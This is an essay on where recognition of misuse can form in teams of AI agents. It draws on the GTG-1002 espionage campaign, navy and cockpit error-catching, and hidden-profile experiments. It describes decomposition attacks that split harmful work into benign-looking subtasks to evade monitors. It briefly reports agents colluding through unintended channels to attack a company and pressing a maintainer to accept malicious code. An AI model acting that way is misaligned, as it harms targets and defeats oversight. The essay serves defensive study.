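# Where Recognition of Harmful Intent Resides in a Team of AI Agents

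## Agent teams, and what it takes to recognise misuse

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its input, writes a reply or calls a software tool, reads the result, and repeats until its task ends. Developers now often divide one job among several agents, each with its own part of the work and its own share of the information. This gets large jobs done faster, but it can also help a person with a harmful purpose, because each part of the work can look ordinary to the agent handling it.

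Misuse is when a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. It is recognised when a usable judgement forms somewhere in the system that the joint work serves such a purpose, whether or not anyone acts on that judgement. With one agent and one conversation, the place to look for the judgement is obvious. In a team, there are several: the agent that divides the work, the agents that carry it out, the messages and files that pass between them, and any outside system that monitors them.

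### How a team of agents works

*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical team, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to answer research questions. The user's question goes to a planner, which Anthropic calls the lead agent and other developers call an orchestrator. The planner works out an approach and saves its plan to a separate memory, because a plan kept only in its context could be lost during a long job. The context is the text an agent has before it when it decides what to do, and it is limited to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words).

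The planner then creates workers. Each one receives an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its subtask. The workers search in parallel, each in its own context, and send condensed findings back to the planner. It combines them and decides whether to create more workers or finish. Once it finishes, a last agent adds the citations.

A handoff is a message that passes a task or a result from one agent to another. An artifact is a made object, such as a saved plan or a shared file, that holds or transforms information for the team. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. Many developers also run a monitor, a separate system that reads traces and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. An agent's or monitor's view is the part of all this activity that it can see.

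In Anthropic's system, information is lost at both handoffs between the planner and a worker. The worker starts from the planner's description of a subtask, which in early versions could be as short as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. The worker then returns a summary of what it read. While the workers run, they cannot coordinate with one another and the planner cannot steer them.

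Each agent's view is deliberately narrow, because separate contexts let the team read far more than one agent could hold. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2 per cent. The team used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Such designs were already in commercial products by August 2025, when Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed Claude Code, Claude Research and Grok 4 Heavy among the systems that run several agents on a task. Giving every agent the full context to help it recognise misuse would remove much of the benefit of using a team.

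### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

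The group had built a framework in which one instance of Claude, the planner, broke a long intrusion into separate technical tasks and passed them to other instances, the workers. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and security professionals run similar tasks when testing systems for their owners. The workers acted, in Anthropic's words, "without access to the broader malicious context".

That broader context did exist in the system. The framework's orchestration logic tracked how far each intrusion had got and gathered results across sessions. Claude also wrote structured files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had taken, the data it had extracted and the progress of the attack, so that one operator could take over from another. Anyone who read those files would have known most of the context. The human operators knew all of it, though they stepped in only occasionally,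 for perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign according to Anthropic's shorter summary under the same title.

How much the planner could see is harder to settle. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says that an "external orchestrator" split up the work in this case, whereas Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to do it. If an ordinary program divided the work, no agent saw the sequence of steps, but if an instance of Claude divided it, that agent saw at least a good part of the sequence and carried on. Anthropic's account is first-hand and deserves more weight, but it is also consistent with Claude dividing the work while a program outside the model tracked the operation's state.

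Anthropic itself could see the traffic that reached its models from many accounts over days. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, explained under oath in December 2025 how this led to the discovery (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers had spread the work over a large network of accounts, each running separate instances of the model on components that often seemed benign but together formed a pattern of malicious behaviour. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems set off a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations.

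Anthropic attributes the first alarm to the sustained nature of the attack, which at its peak produced thousands of requests, often several per second. Neither the company nor Graham identifies the exact signal. In both accounts, recognition came from outside the team of agents and after the intrusions had begun. Software flagged activity for review, and people then worked out what it was. When a congressman asked why detection had taken two weeks, Graham said one reason was that the attack had been split into parts that looked benign.

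A single company's account of the misuse of its own product is weak evidence for general claims, but the pattern has recurred. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same operating model has since spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from the rest.

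### Misuse, honest error and misconduct

Teams of agents also go wrong when nobody intends harm. In an early version of its research system, Anthropic found one worker investigating the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains, because the planner's instructions were too vague. Checking the results can catch such an error because the output doesn't match what the user wanted.

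A check for errors does not detect misuse, because every worker may do its subtask perfectly, and better work makes the outcome worse. Errors can even hinder the misuser. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic saw Claude overstate its findings and sometimes invent data, including credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A quality monitor that corrected those mistakes would have helped the operators.

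Misconduct by the agents themselves differs from misuse, where the purpose comes from a person outside the team and may never appear in any worker's trace. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses GTG-1002 alongside two cases disclosed in August 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents coordinated through unintended channels to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. No user had asked for either action, so the agents' own traces could contain the harmful plan. Some of the OpenAI agents did reason in writing that they should continue because their peers were doing the same.

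### A running example and its harmless twin

Espionage is specialised, so a domestic case shows the difficulty more plainly. Suppose a user wants to find and follow someone who moved away to escape them. A planner divides the job among four workers. One summarises the person's working life, one compares several towns, one arranges dates into a weekly timetable, and one plans a journey. None of the four has reason to object to its task.

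Now suppose the user is a court officer who must deliver legal papers to the same person. The planner hands out the same four subtasks, perhaps in the same words. This request is harmless, so any proposal for detecting the pursuer has to allow it.

The usual description of divided misuse does not account for the twin. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a harmful intent *h* that a user splits into sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, which together can accomplish *h*, though no single one can. This definition explains why a worker's view is too narrow. In the running example, however, the four results together show where a person is likely to be and when, which is what both the pursuer and the officer want. Joining the results therefore reveals the activity but not its purpose. GTG-1002 also has a twin, the authorised security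 test, which uses many of the same tools.

The pursuer and the officer differ in their relation to the person, the reason for the move, and what they mean to do on arrival. Those facts might be in the opening message, a shared file, or a conversation from the week before. But if the pursuer never mentions them or lies, they might be nowhere in the system, and then no rearrangement of agents and monitors can reveal them. At most, a designer could have the system ask about them or require proof of the officer's errand.

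### Four requirements

Recognising misuse has an effect only if four requirements are met. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied ship navigators, drew up a related list for catching errors, but that list has to be adapted for misuse.

An agent has access only to the evidence in its context. If the fact that the person fled appears only in the user's first message to the planner, the worker that plans the journey cannot take it into account.

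Interpreting the evidence requires background knowledge. A monitor might read all four traces and still need to know that an interest in one named person's whereabouts and routine is typical of stalking, and that court officers have a lawful interest in much the same information.

A model can have the facts in its context and be able to interpret them, but not consider whether the job is harmful, because its instructions concern a timetable. This inattention is easy to confuse with a lack of knowledge. Anderson notes a general weakness of this kind in today's language models, which seldom link results from different fields on their own, although they often know enough to do so and can work out the link when asked. His remark concerns the discovery of software flaws, so it supports the distinction between attention and knowledge but doesn't show how often inattention explains a missed case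 of misuse.

Authority to act determines what an agent can do once it has judged that a job is misuse. A suspicious worker can perhaps decline its own subtask, but the planner may then give it to another worker. Stopping the whole job takes a planner, a monitor or a person with the power to do so. Recognition in the strict sense comes before any action, so an agent may well recognise misuse and be unable to prevent it.

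The four requirements are kept separate because a lack of each has a different remedy. Showing an agent more information helps if it lacked the evidence. If it had the evidence but never considered whether it was seeing misuse, more text doesn't help and may make matters worse by burying the telling detail. In the GTG-1002 case, the requirements were met only in stages. Anthropic's automated systems had access to the traffic and drew attention to part of it, while the investigators had the knowledge to interpret what they found and the authority to ban accounts.

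### Measuring detection

Experiments on monitors report standard figures such as recall and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are harmful and a monitor flags 8 of them, its recall is 80 per cent. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless jobs, its false-positive rate is 10 per cent.

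At those rates, the monitor has raised 107 alarms, of which only 8 are real, about one in thirteen. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless jobs, the same monitor would raise 450 alarms, of which 400 would be real. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in benchmarks designed to study it. They therefore report recall while holding the false-positive rate below 10 per cent, since neither rate depends on how common misuse is. A company with millions of harmless users would probably want a far lower limit.

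Most monitors give each case a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold raises both recall and false positives. The AUC (also written AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful jobs score 9 and 5 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2, the harmful job scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the running example, the four subtasks are identical for the pursuer and the officer, so a monitor that saw only those subtasks would have to score both alike and could do no better than 0.5, however capable its model.

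The unit of counting can change the result as much as the choice of monitor can. Brown and colleagues, whose monitor compares accounts, count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any harmful request within it. By that rule, a monitor that flags only the journey-planning worker has caught the pursuer, even though it has flagged only one of the four traces. The campaign figure would also be the same if the flag came after the other three workers had delivered their results, so Brown and colleagues also report how many turns an attacker completes before the first flag.

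## How ship navigators and cockpit crews catch errors

Some human teams that divide work among specialists are good at noticing when a member makes a mistake. Edwin Hutchins, of the University of California, San Diego, studied two kinds of these teams firsthand, US Navy ship navigators and airline cockpit crews. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, dates the start of this work to November 1980, when he spent most of a day on the bridge of a navy ship he had boarded to study its steam engine operators.

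Hutchins's theory, distributed cognition, treats a team and its instruments as one system that calculates and remembers. An observer can watch a number pass from a telescopic sight to a logbook to a chart, even though the navigator's thoughts are hidden. Hutchins could therefore follow, step by step, how a fact that one member holds becomes visible to another. AI agents must also make facts visible to each other if their team is to recognise misuse, although a harmful purpose leaves different signs from an error.

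### One position fix

One person can usually navigate a ship on the open sea. When a large ship enters or leaves port, it has little room to manoeuvre and the calculations are too much for one person, so a team of up to ten does the navigating. In Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Charles Bazerman describes the team on the USS Palau, an amphibious helicopter transport, navigating San Diego harbour. The team fixes the ship's position on a chart, usually every three minutes.

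A fix depends on bearings, which are the directions of landmarks from the ship, in degrees. If the navigator knows the bearing of a lighthouse, the ship must lie somewhere on a line through the lighthouse in that direction.

Two sailors, the pelorus operators, stand on opposite sides of the ship. They sight three landmarks the team has already chosen when they get a signal over the intercom. Each operator looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark together with a scale from the ship's gyrocompass, and reads the bearing. The operators report the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.

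The recorder writes each bearing in a log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The plotter sets it on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws the line on the chart. The three lines enclose a small triangle, and the ship is inside it or close by. Meanwhile, another sailor measures and records the water depth. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work. From time to time the team compares the visual fixes with radar, satellite positions and dead reckoning, which is an estimate from the ship's course, speed and time under way.

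The bearing changes form at each step, and each form preserves different information. The operator sees both the landmark and its direction through the alidade, but only while the sight stays on target. The spoken number disappears at once. The log keeps the number as three digits but doesn't show the harbour. On the chart, the number becomes a line next to the coastline, the printed depths and the ship's earlier positions. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, a reading guide for a course on the book, describes the team as computing by passing information from one medium to the next in this way.

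Hardly anyone in the chain needs to understand all of it. A pelorus operator has to find a landmark, read a scale at the right moment and speak without talking over someone else. Bazerman observes that even the navigator, who has an overview from long experience, works mainly from the charts and logs, and that nobody is aware of everything at any one moment.

### Where a wrong bearing shows up

Suppose a bearing-taker reports 075 when the true bearing is 057. The bearing-taker is the only person looking at the landmark and so has the best chance of noticing the error. *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins's study of navy navigation teams, found that bearing-takers often miss errors they could have recognised. They act as meter readers, because their job is to report three digits and doesn't require them to think about the direction those digits stand for. They know what the plotter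 does with the number but have little reason to think about it.

The next chance to catch the error comes when the operator says the number and the recorder repeats it. Anyone within earshot who knows roughly where the landmark is may object, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

The plotter's task, however, is designed to expose such errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, but they will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so the plotter always draws a third. The further the third line passes from that crossing, the larger the triangle the three lines form. If a landmark is at distance *d* and the reading is off by an angle *δ*, the line misses the ship's true position by *d* × sin *δ*. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 65 metres. Swapping the last two digits of 057 gives an error of 18 degrees and moves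 the line by more than 1,100 metres, which a plotter is unlikely to overlook.

The large triangle shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the bad bearing. To find it, the plotter has to check the log or ask for new sightings. The test can also miss a compass fault that turns all three bearings by the same angle. Such a fault usually opens up the triangle, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the three lines still meet at a single point, in the wrong place. The team would then need another kind of evidence, such as a depth reading that doesn't fit the chart.

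In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on the gCaptain maritime forum, a contributor who saw navy bridges at work from 1972 to 1987 says Hutchins's account matches what he saw. He adds that a second team, in the ship's combat information centre, plotted the position by radar at the same time. Its fixes served as a comparison and as a backup if visibility suddenly dropped. One person's recollection is weak evidence of general practice, but the arrangement makes sense because a second team with a different instrument is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

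These checks all compare a result with what it should be, so they would miss a harmful job that every worker does accurately. The plotter also has an accurate chart to work from, whereas nobody has prepared a comparable reference for checking users' purposes. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who contributed to the same symposium, points out that one body of nautical engineers and cartographers made the landmarks and the chart to match.

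### Landing speeds in a cockpit

On an airliner, one pilot looks up a set of speeds that both pilots must use for landing. The wings are designed for fast flight, so to fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats at the front of each wing and flaps at the back. These enlarge the wing and let it hold the aircraft up at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft is too close to a stall, in which the wing can no longer hold it up. Extending the slats and flaps fully at the start would avoid that danger but strain the flaps. The crew therefore has to change each setting near the right speed, then hold the landing speed, called Vref, on the final approach.

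*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* explains how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 manage this. Hutchins based it on an airline's operations manual, his own pilot training and more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer. He describes normal practice in stylised form because he thought real examples would swamp readers in technical detail.

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. The crew has a booklet of speed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds. The pilot opens it to the card for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. On the card for 122,000 pounds, the minimum speed is 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 knots with the slats out and 152 knots with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.

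The pilots then copy these four speeds onto their airspeed dials, which have small sliding markers called bugs around the rim. The pilot who is not flying says the numbers aloud, the other reads them back, and each sets the bugs on one dial. The speeds are now on a card and two dials, and possibly in both pilots' memories.

As the aircraft slows and the needle nears the first bug on the dial, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot, who should first check that the speed is right for that setting, moves the flap handle to the matching label. The bugs divide the dial into regions, and the pilots have learned which wing setting goes with each. They only need to see whether the needle is near a bug, so they don't have to remember 227, read the current speed as a number and compare the two.

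Such markers let the crew do the job with less remembering and more looking, but they don't improve the pilots' memories. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call them memory aids, as people often do. "Speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds", he writes. He makes a similar argument about navigation tools in *Cognition in the Wild*. Latour quotes a passage in which each tool presents the user with "a different sort of cognitive problem".

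An orange bug inside the airspeed dial marks the target speed on the final approach. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Pilots discovered this use, which no designer had intended. An engineer who wrote the specification for the same instrument on two Boeing aircraft told Hutchins that the specification doesn't give a width for the base. The draughtsmen had sized the bug to be easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

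The pilot who is not flying also says aloud what the dial shows. At 500 feet this pilot might call "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is 500 feet above the airfield, four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute. Once the flaps are in their final position, this pilot must also call out any deviation of more than five knots from the approach speed. The pilot who is flying is busy looking at other things by then and can hear the speed instead of reading it.

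During the final approach checklist, each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card, and confirms aloud that they match. This should catch a bug in the wrong place, or a speed with two digits swapped, which Hutchins thinks is probably the most common mistake in reading the card. But if a pilot opened the booklet at the wrong weight, the check would miss the error, because both dials would agree with the card and with each other even though every speed was wrong.

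The printed card also helps the crew find that mistake, because it shows the weight those speeds are for. Pilots normally place it a few inches below the panel that displays the aircraft's actual weight, so they can compare the two at a glance. In Hutchins's terms, the card is a memory of the decision as well as of the speeds. Many handoffs between AI agents lack this feature. If a worker returns only a condensed finding, the planner can't easily check the assumptions behind it.

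Hutchins writes that he never saw a crew fail to work out and set its approach speeds. This is good evidence that crews follow the procedure, but it doesn't measure how well the checks work, because he doesn't report the number of wrong cards or misplaced bugs, or the share that the other pilot noticed.

### What a team member needs in order to notice

The study by Seifert and Hutchins comes closer to measuring this. They observed navigation on several ships during real operations, both by a lone navigator and by a full team, and took notes each time. They also recorded audio extensively on two ships, and both audio and video on another. When they looked closely, they found "surprisingly high rates of error", but someone on the team detected and corrected virtually all of the errors. An observer who saw only the finished position fixes would not have suspected that the team made many mistakes.

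The paper does not list how many errors the researchers saw, how many the team caught or who caught them, so "virtually all" cannot be converted into a recall figure. An error that both the team and the researchers missed would not have entered the record. According to the paper, the plotter finds many errors when drawing the lines, and people keeping an eye on their neighbours find many others.

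They list four conditions necessary for detecting an error. The first is that the detector has access to "the errorful behavior or some indication of it". This wording is broad enough to include the plotter, who never sees the operator misread the scale but does see the triangle grow.

The detector must also know something to judge what happened against. In the wording above, this can be knowledge of the process or an expectation about its correct outcome. The conference version, by Seifert and Hutchins (1989), mentions only knowledge of the outcome. That is largely enough to detect an error, since a plotter need only know that three good lines nearly meet. Working out the cause also takes some knowledge of the process, such as how an operator reads an alidade.

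The third element is attention, because someone catching an error has to watch the behaviour and compare it with what ought to happen. When the workload is heavy, people make more errors and have less attention for other people's. The fourth is perspective. An operator reads a bearing as digits and a plotter reads it as a direction, so they notice different mistakes. Perspective seems mainly to explain why two people with the same information attend to different parts of it, so it may not be a separate requirement.

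The first three elements correspond to the evidence, background knowledge and attention needed to recognise misuse. The list leaves out authority to act, which matters less on a ship. If a sailor questions a doubtful bearing, the operator will probably take another, because everyone on board wants to know where the ship is. A person who has divided up a harmful job, by contrast, wants it to continue.

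Seifert and Hutchins suggest adding an indication of the full 360 degrees to the bearing-takers' display, which showed only part of the compass circle. This would remind the sailors that a number stands for a direction, and they might then catch an implausible reading before reporting it. But someone who knows what the reading ought to be may begin to see what they expect. Not knowing the chart makes some errors harder for bearing-takers to catch, but it also keeps their readings independent.

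Designers of agent teams face a similar choice when they decide how much of the overall job to describe to each worker. A fuller description gives the worker more evidence, but if it comes from the planner, it also includes the planner's interpretation, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

### Who can see and hear whom

Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the team's activity that a member can see or hear. On the bridge, the recorder speaks each bearing aloud, so others besides the plotter can hear it. A pelorus operator, alone on the wing of the bridge, has the intercom but cannot see the chart. According to Seifert and Hutchins, a team can potentially catch more errors when its members do more of their work where others can see or overhear it. They add that a wide horizon causes distraction.

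*Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of teams that worked together to track dangerous people, offers some support from another setting. Members of one cell sat together, while members of another worked in different places. Both cells had misunderstandings, but the one that sat together cleared them up much earlier. In one of the distributed cell's runs, a land commander reported a terrorist at a ferry quay and suspicious people at a cottage, but the shared record listed at least three suspects gathering somewhere else. The cell spent much of its effort on these suspects, and the misunderstanding lasted for the rest of the operation. Members could have phoned one another to check, but they did not.

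The example shows a risk of shared records. Unlike a spoken error, which is lost unless someone repeats it, a written error stays in the record and can mislead every later reader. The same risk applies to a file that several AI agents share. If the planner records the pursuer's cover story as fact, every worker that reads the file will start by assuming it is true.

A team can also have accurate instruments and still fail to put their readings together. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research, explains the separate collisions of two warships, the USS Fitzgerald and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, this way. Both crews had sufficient data on radar and other displays before the collision, but the review argues that they never turned it into a shared understanding they could act on. This is an interpretation after the fact, and some of the suggested causes, such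 as the crews' trust in their first assessments, are only possibilities.

Some of the ships that Seifert and Hutchins studied had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who looked at the work as a whole. The evaluator took no part in the calculations, but watched how the team did them and considered whether the result fit the physical world. A monitor in a team of AI agents has a similar role. The evaluator's role takes up the time of an expert who could otherwise help with the work and perhaps prevent errors. Evaluators also tend to find errors late, often well after a team member could have caught them.

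### Learning the job where others can see

Sailors who join a navigation team start with the simplest jobs, taking readings, and with experience move on to processing the readings that others take. They advance through the jobs in the same order that a bearing passes through the team, so anyone who receives a number has already done the job that produced it and knows how it can go wrong.

Seifert and Hutchins consider this overlap especially good for catching errors. They note that such teams do not have to work this way and that the Navy apparently did not intend it. A team that recruited plotters straight from a classroom might have the same positions, instruments and procedures but be worse at catching errors.

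Agents that run on copies of one model already have much of this overlap, because training gave the planner the same knowledge as its workers. But catching errors on a ship also depends on the bearing reaching the experienced person in a form that reveals the error, and a team of agents does not automatically have an equivalent.

The navy teams rely on learning by doing, so novices must be free to make mistakes. In one episode, a ship was directly west of the harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice on board how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured the distance the ship covers in an hour and marked off four such lengths on the chart, westward from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching told him that the ship would have to turn back before reaching that mark to return by 1600.

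The right method is to subtract the time needed to get home from the four hours available, then go west for half of what is left. If the ship was already one hour from harbour, three hours would remain, and it could continue west for an hour and a half. It would then be two and a half hours from harbour and return on time. The novice's mark would be four hours from harbour, and the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900.

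The experienced sailor saw the mistake because the novice worked out the distance on a chart in front of him. The sailor could tell what the novice had understood as well as what he had got wrong. If the novice had done the sum in his head and announced only the result, the sailor would have had to repeat the calculation to check it, and might never have learned where the reasoning failed.

When a colleague corrects such an error in public, everyone who sees it can learn from it, including people who will later have to correct others. But the current job contains more errors, and other members must spend time on them. A busy colleague may only complain, which teaches the novice little. Seifert and Hutchins identify these trade-offs but know of no way to quantify them. The trade-off is worse for misuse, because an intrusion or a stalker's journey that a team recognises halfway through may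 already have done harm. It makes more sense for developers to let agents fail in tests, where there are no real victims.

### Whether the team itself knows anything

Hutchins concludes from his studies that teams can have cognitive properties that can't be found by examining each member alone. He treats cognition as a kind of computation, and applies the term to what people do with artifacts and with one another as well as to what goes on in a single head. He counts as a system's memory anything the system creates, saves and later uses to organise its activity. By that definition a cockpit can remember its speeds even when both pilots have forgotten the numbers, because the speed bugs on the airspeed indicator stay where the pilots put them. The pilots still have to remember what each bug means.

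An equipment failure on the Palau also supports looking at the team as a whole. When the ship lost its gyrocompass, the navigators found a new way to divide the work. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8* explains that no representation of the team's overall activity guided this change. The new arrangement emerged from the interaction of many factors, only some of them in the sailors' heads. A team can evidently arrive at an effective organisation that none of its members designed.

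Latour goes further than Hutchins. He writes in the review symposium that thinking is a property of the navigation team, and that it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute".

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepts the idea of distributed cognition but disagrees with others about what follows from it. *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* argues that we can understand why such systems matter while restricting agency to the humans in them. Giere prefers to think of these systems more as hybrids of ordinary people and physical artifacts than as unified wholes. He therefore denies that a system must know things, have a mind or be conscious because it performs distributed cognition. *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, his reply to a critic, defends the view that scientific cognition is centred on humans even though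 it extends beyond them.

Giere and Hutchins could agree about every movement on the bridge and still disagree about what a word like "remember" implies. In everyday use, someone who remembers a speed knows it. Hutchins uses the word in a narrower, functional sense, in which a cockpit can remember a speed. Giere argues that it doesn't follow that the cockpit knows the speed. He seems right, but his objection doesn't undermine Hutchins's description of how the speed bugs work. The logicians' term "distributed knowledge" means something different, namely what the members of a group would know if they pooled everything each of them knows.

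The distinction matters when deciding whether a team has recognised misuse. The agents' shared files in the GTG-1002 campaign were a memory of the operation in Hutchins's sense, but a file cannot judge whether the operation is harmful. Speed bugs work because airline procedures require a pilot to watch the dial and speak up when the needle strays. A log of agent activity needs a reader with a similar duty. Giere would reserve that role for a person, but he was distinguishing people from their instruments, and an AI agent differs from a chart or an airspeed dial if it can read the log and conclude that the job is harmful.

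## Why groups miss what their members jointly know

A team can hold strong evidence of misuse and still fail to recognise the misuse. Suppose that, in the running example, the worker summarising the person's career finds a news report naming a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away from the person. The worker planning the journey has the traveller's name for the booking. If the two names match, the user is almost certainly the pursuer and not the court officer. But neither worker has both names to compare.

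Groups of people also fail to join facts like these, even when they meet to discuss them and everyone wants the right answer.

### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows point to the wrong answer, while the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members, so no member can find it alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gave the first experimental demonstration.

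In one example, three people are choosing between options A and B. There are eleven equally convincing facts, seven for A and four for B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would have seven facts for A and four for B, and would choose A.

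Stasser and Titus predicted that groups would seldom do this, partly because a fact that many people know is more likely to come up. If each member of a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to recall and argue from facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

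To test this, they had students read about three invented candidates for student body president and choose the best one in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and the descriptions made B or C look better. Together, the members of each of these groups still had all the information.

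Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Where the descriptions favoured B, the share of individuals who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. The seven groups with divided information that chose A each happened to include at least two members who preferred A from the start. Discussion improved members' recall of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not their recall of the scattered facts.

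The students failed even though the experimenters had warned them that other members might have different information. Disagreement didn't help either. Groups in which two members had descriptions favouring B and two had descriptions favouring C were no better at discovering that A was the right answer.

Later work supports the general result. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), 65 studies together show that groups spend much more time on shared facts than on unique ones, and solve hidden profiles far less often than fully informed groups. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only how much unshared information a group discussed affected the quality of its decision.

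Misuse divided among agents can have the same structure. The planner's instructions may give every worker the same innocent explanation of the job, while the clues against it are split among the workers' contexts. Each clue alone is too weak to overturn the shared explanation.

### Language models on the same test

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden profiles to groups of AI agents. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. All four know that a bridge leads to one town and a tunnel to another, that both towns are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a nearby hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is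 about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which can also be reached by a driveway.

Across 15 models, groups with divided information reached the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the information. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. But larger models and better individual reasoners did not reliably do better in groups, so newer models may still have the problem.

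Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for people given all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents given all the facts. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for the agents.

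The researchers then changed the discussion to find out where it went wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 18 tasks.

| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange facts and objections before voting | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6 | 98.2 |

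Both models nearly always found the answer once all the facts were shared, so their earlier failures came mostly from withholding facts rather than from poor reasoning. A summary helped GPT-4.1 much less, since it can include only what someone has already mentioned. In the exchange that worked better, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, over two rounds before the vote.

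Telling agents to share their information was less effective than having the software share it. On the three tasks also given to people, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7 per cent. More rounds of discussion did not solve the problem either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20, though with three tasks that drop could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some, so the tasks don't represent ordinary teamwork. The agents also had a question to answer and a list of possible answers. Workers in a misuse case are told to write a timetable, and no one asks them whether it is for a stalker. In that respect, the experiments probably understate the difficulty of recognizing misuse.

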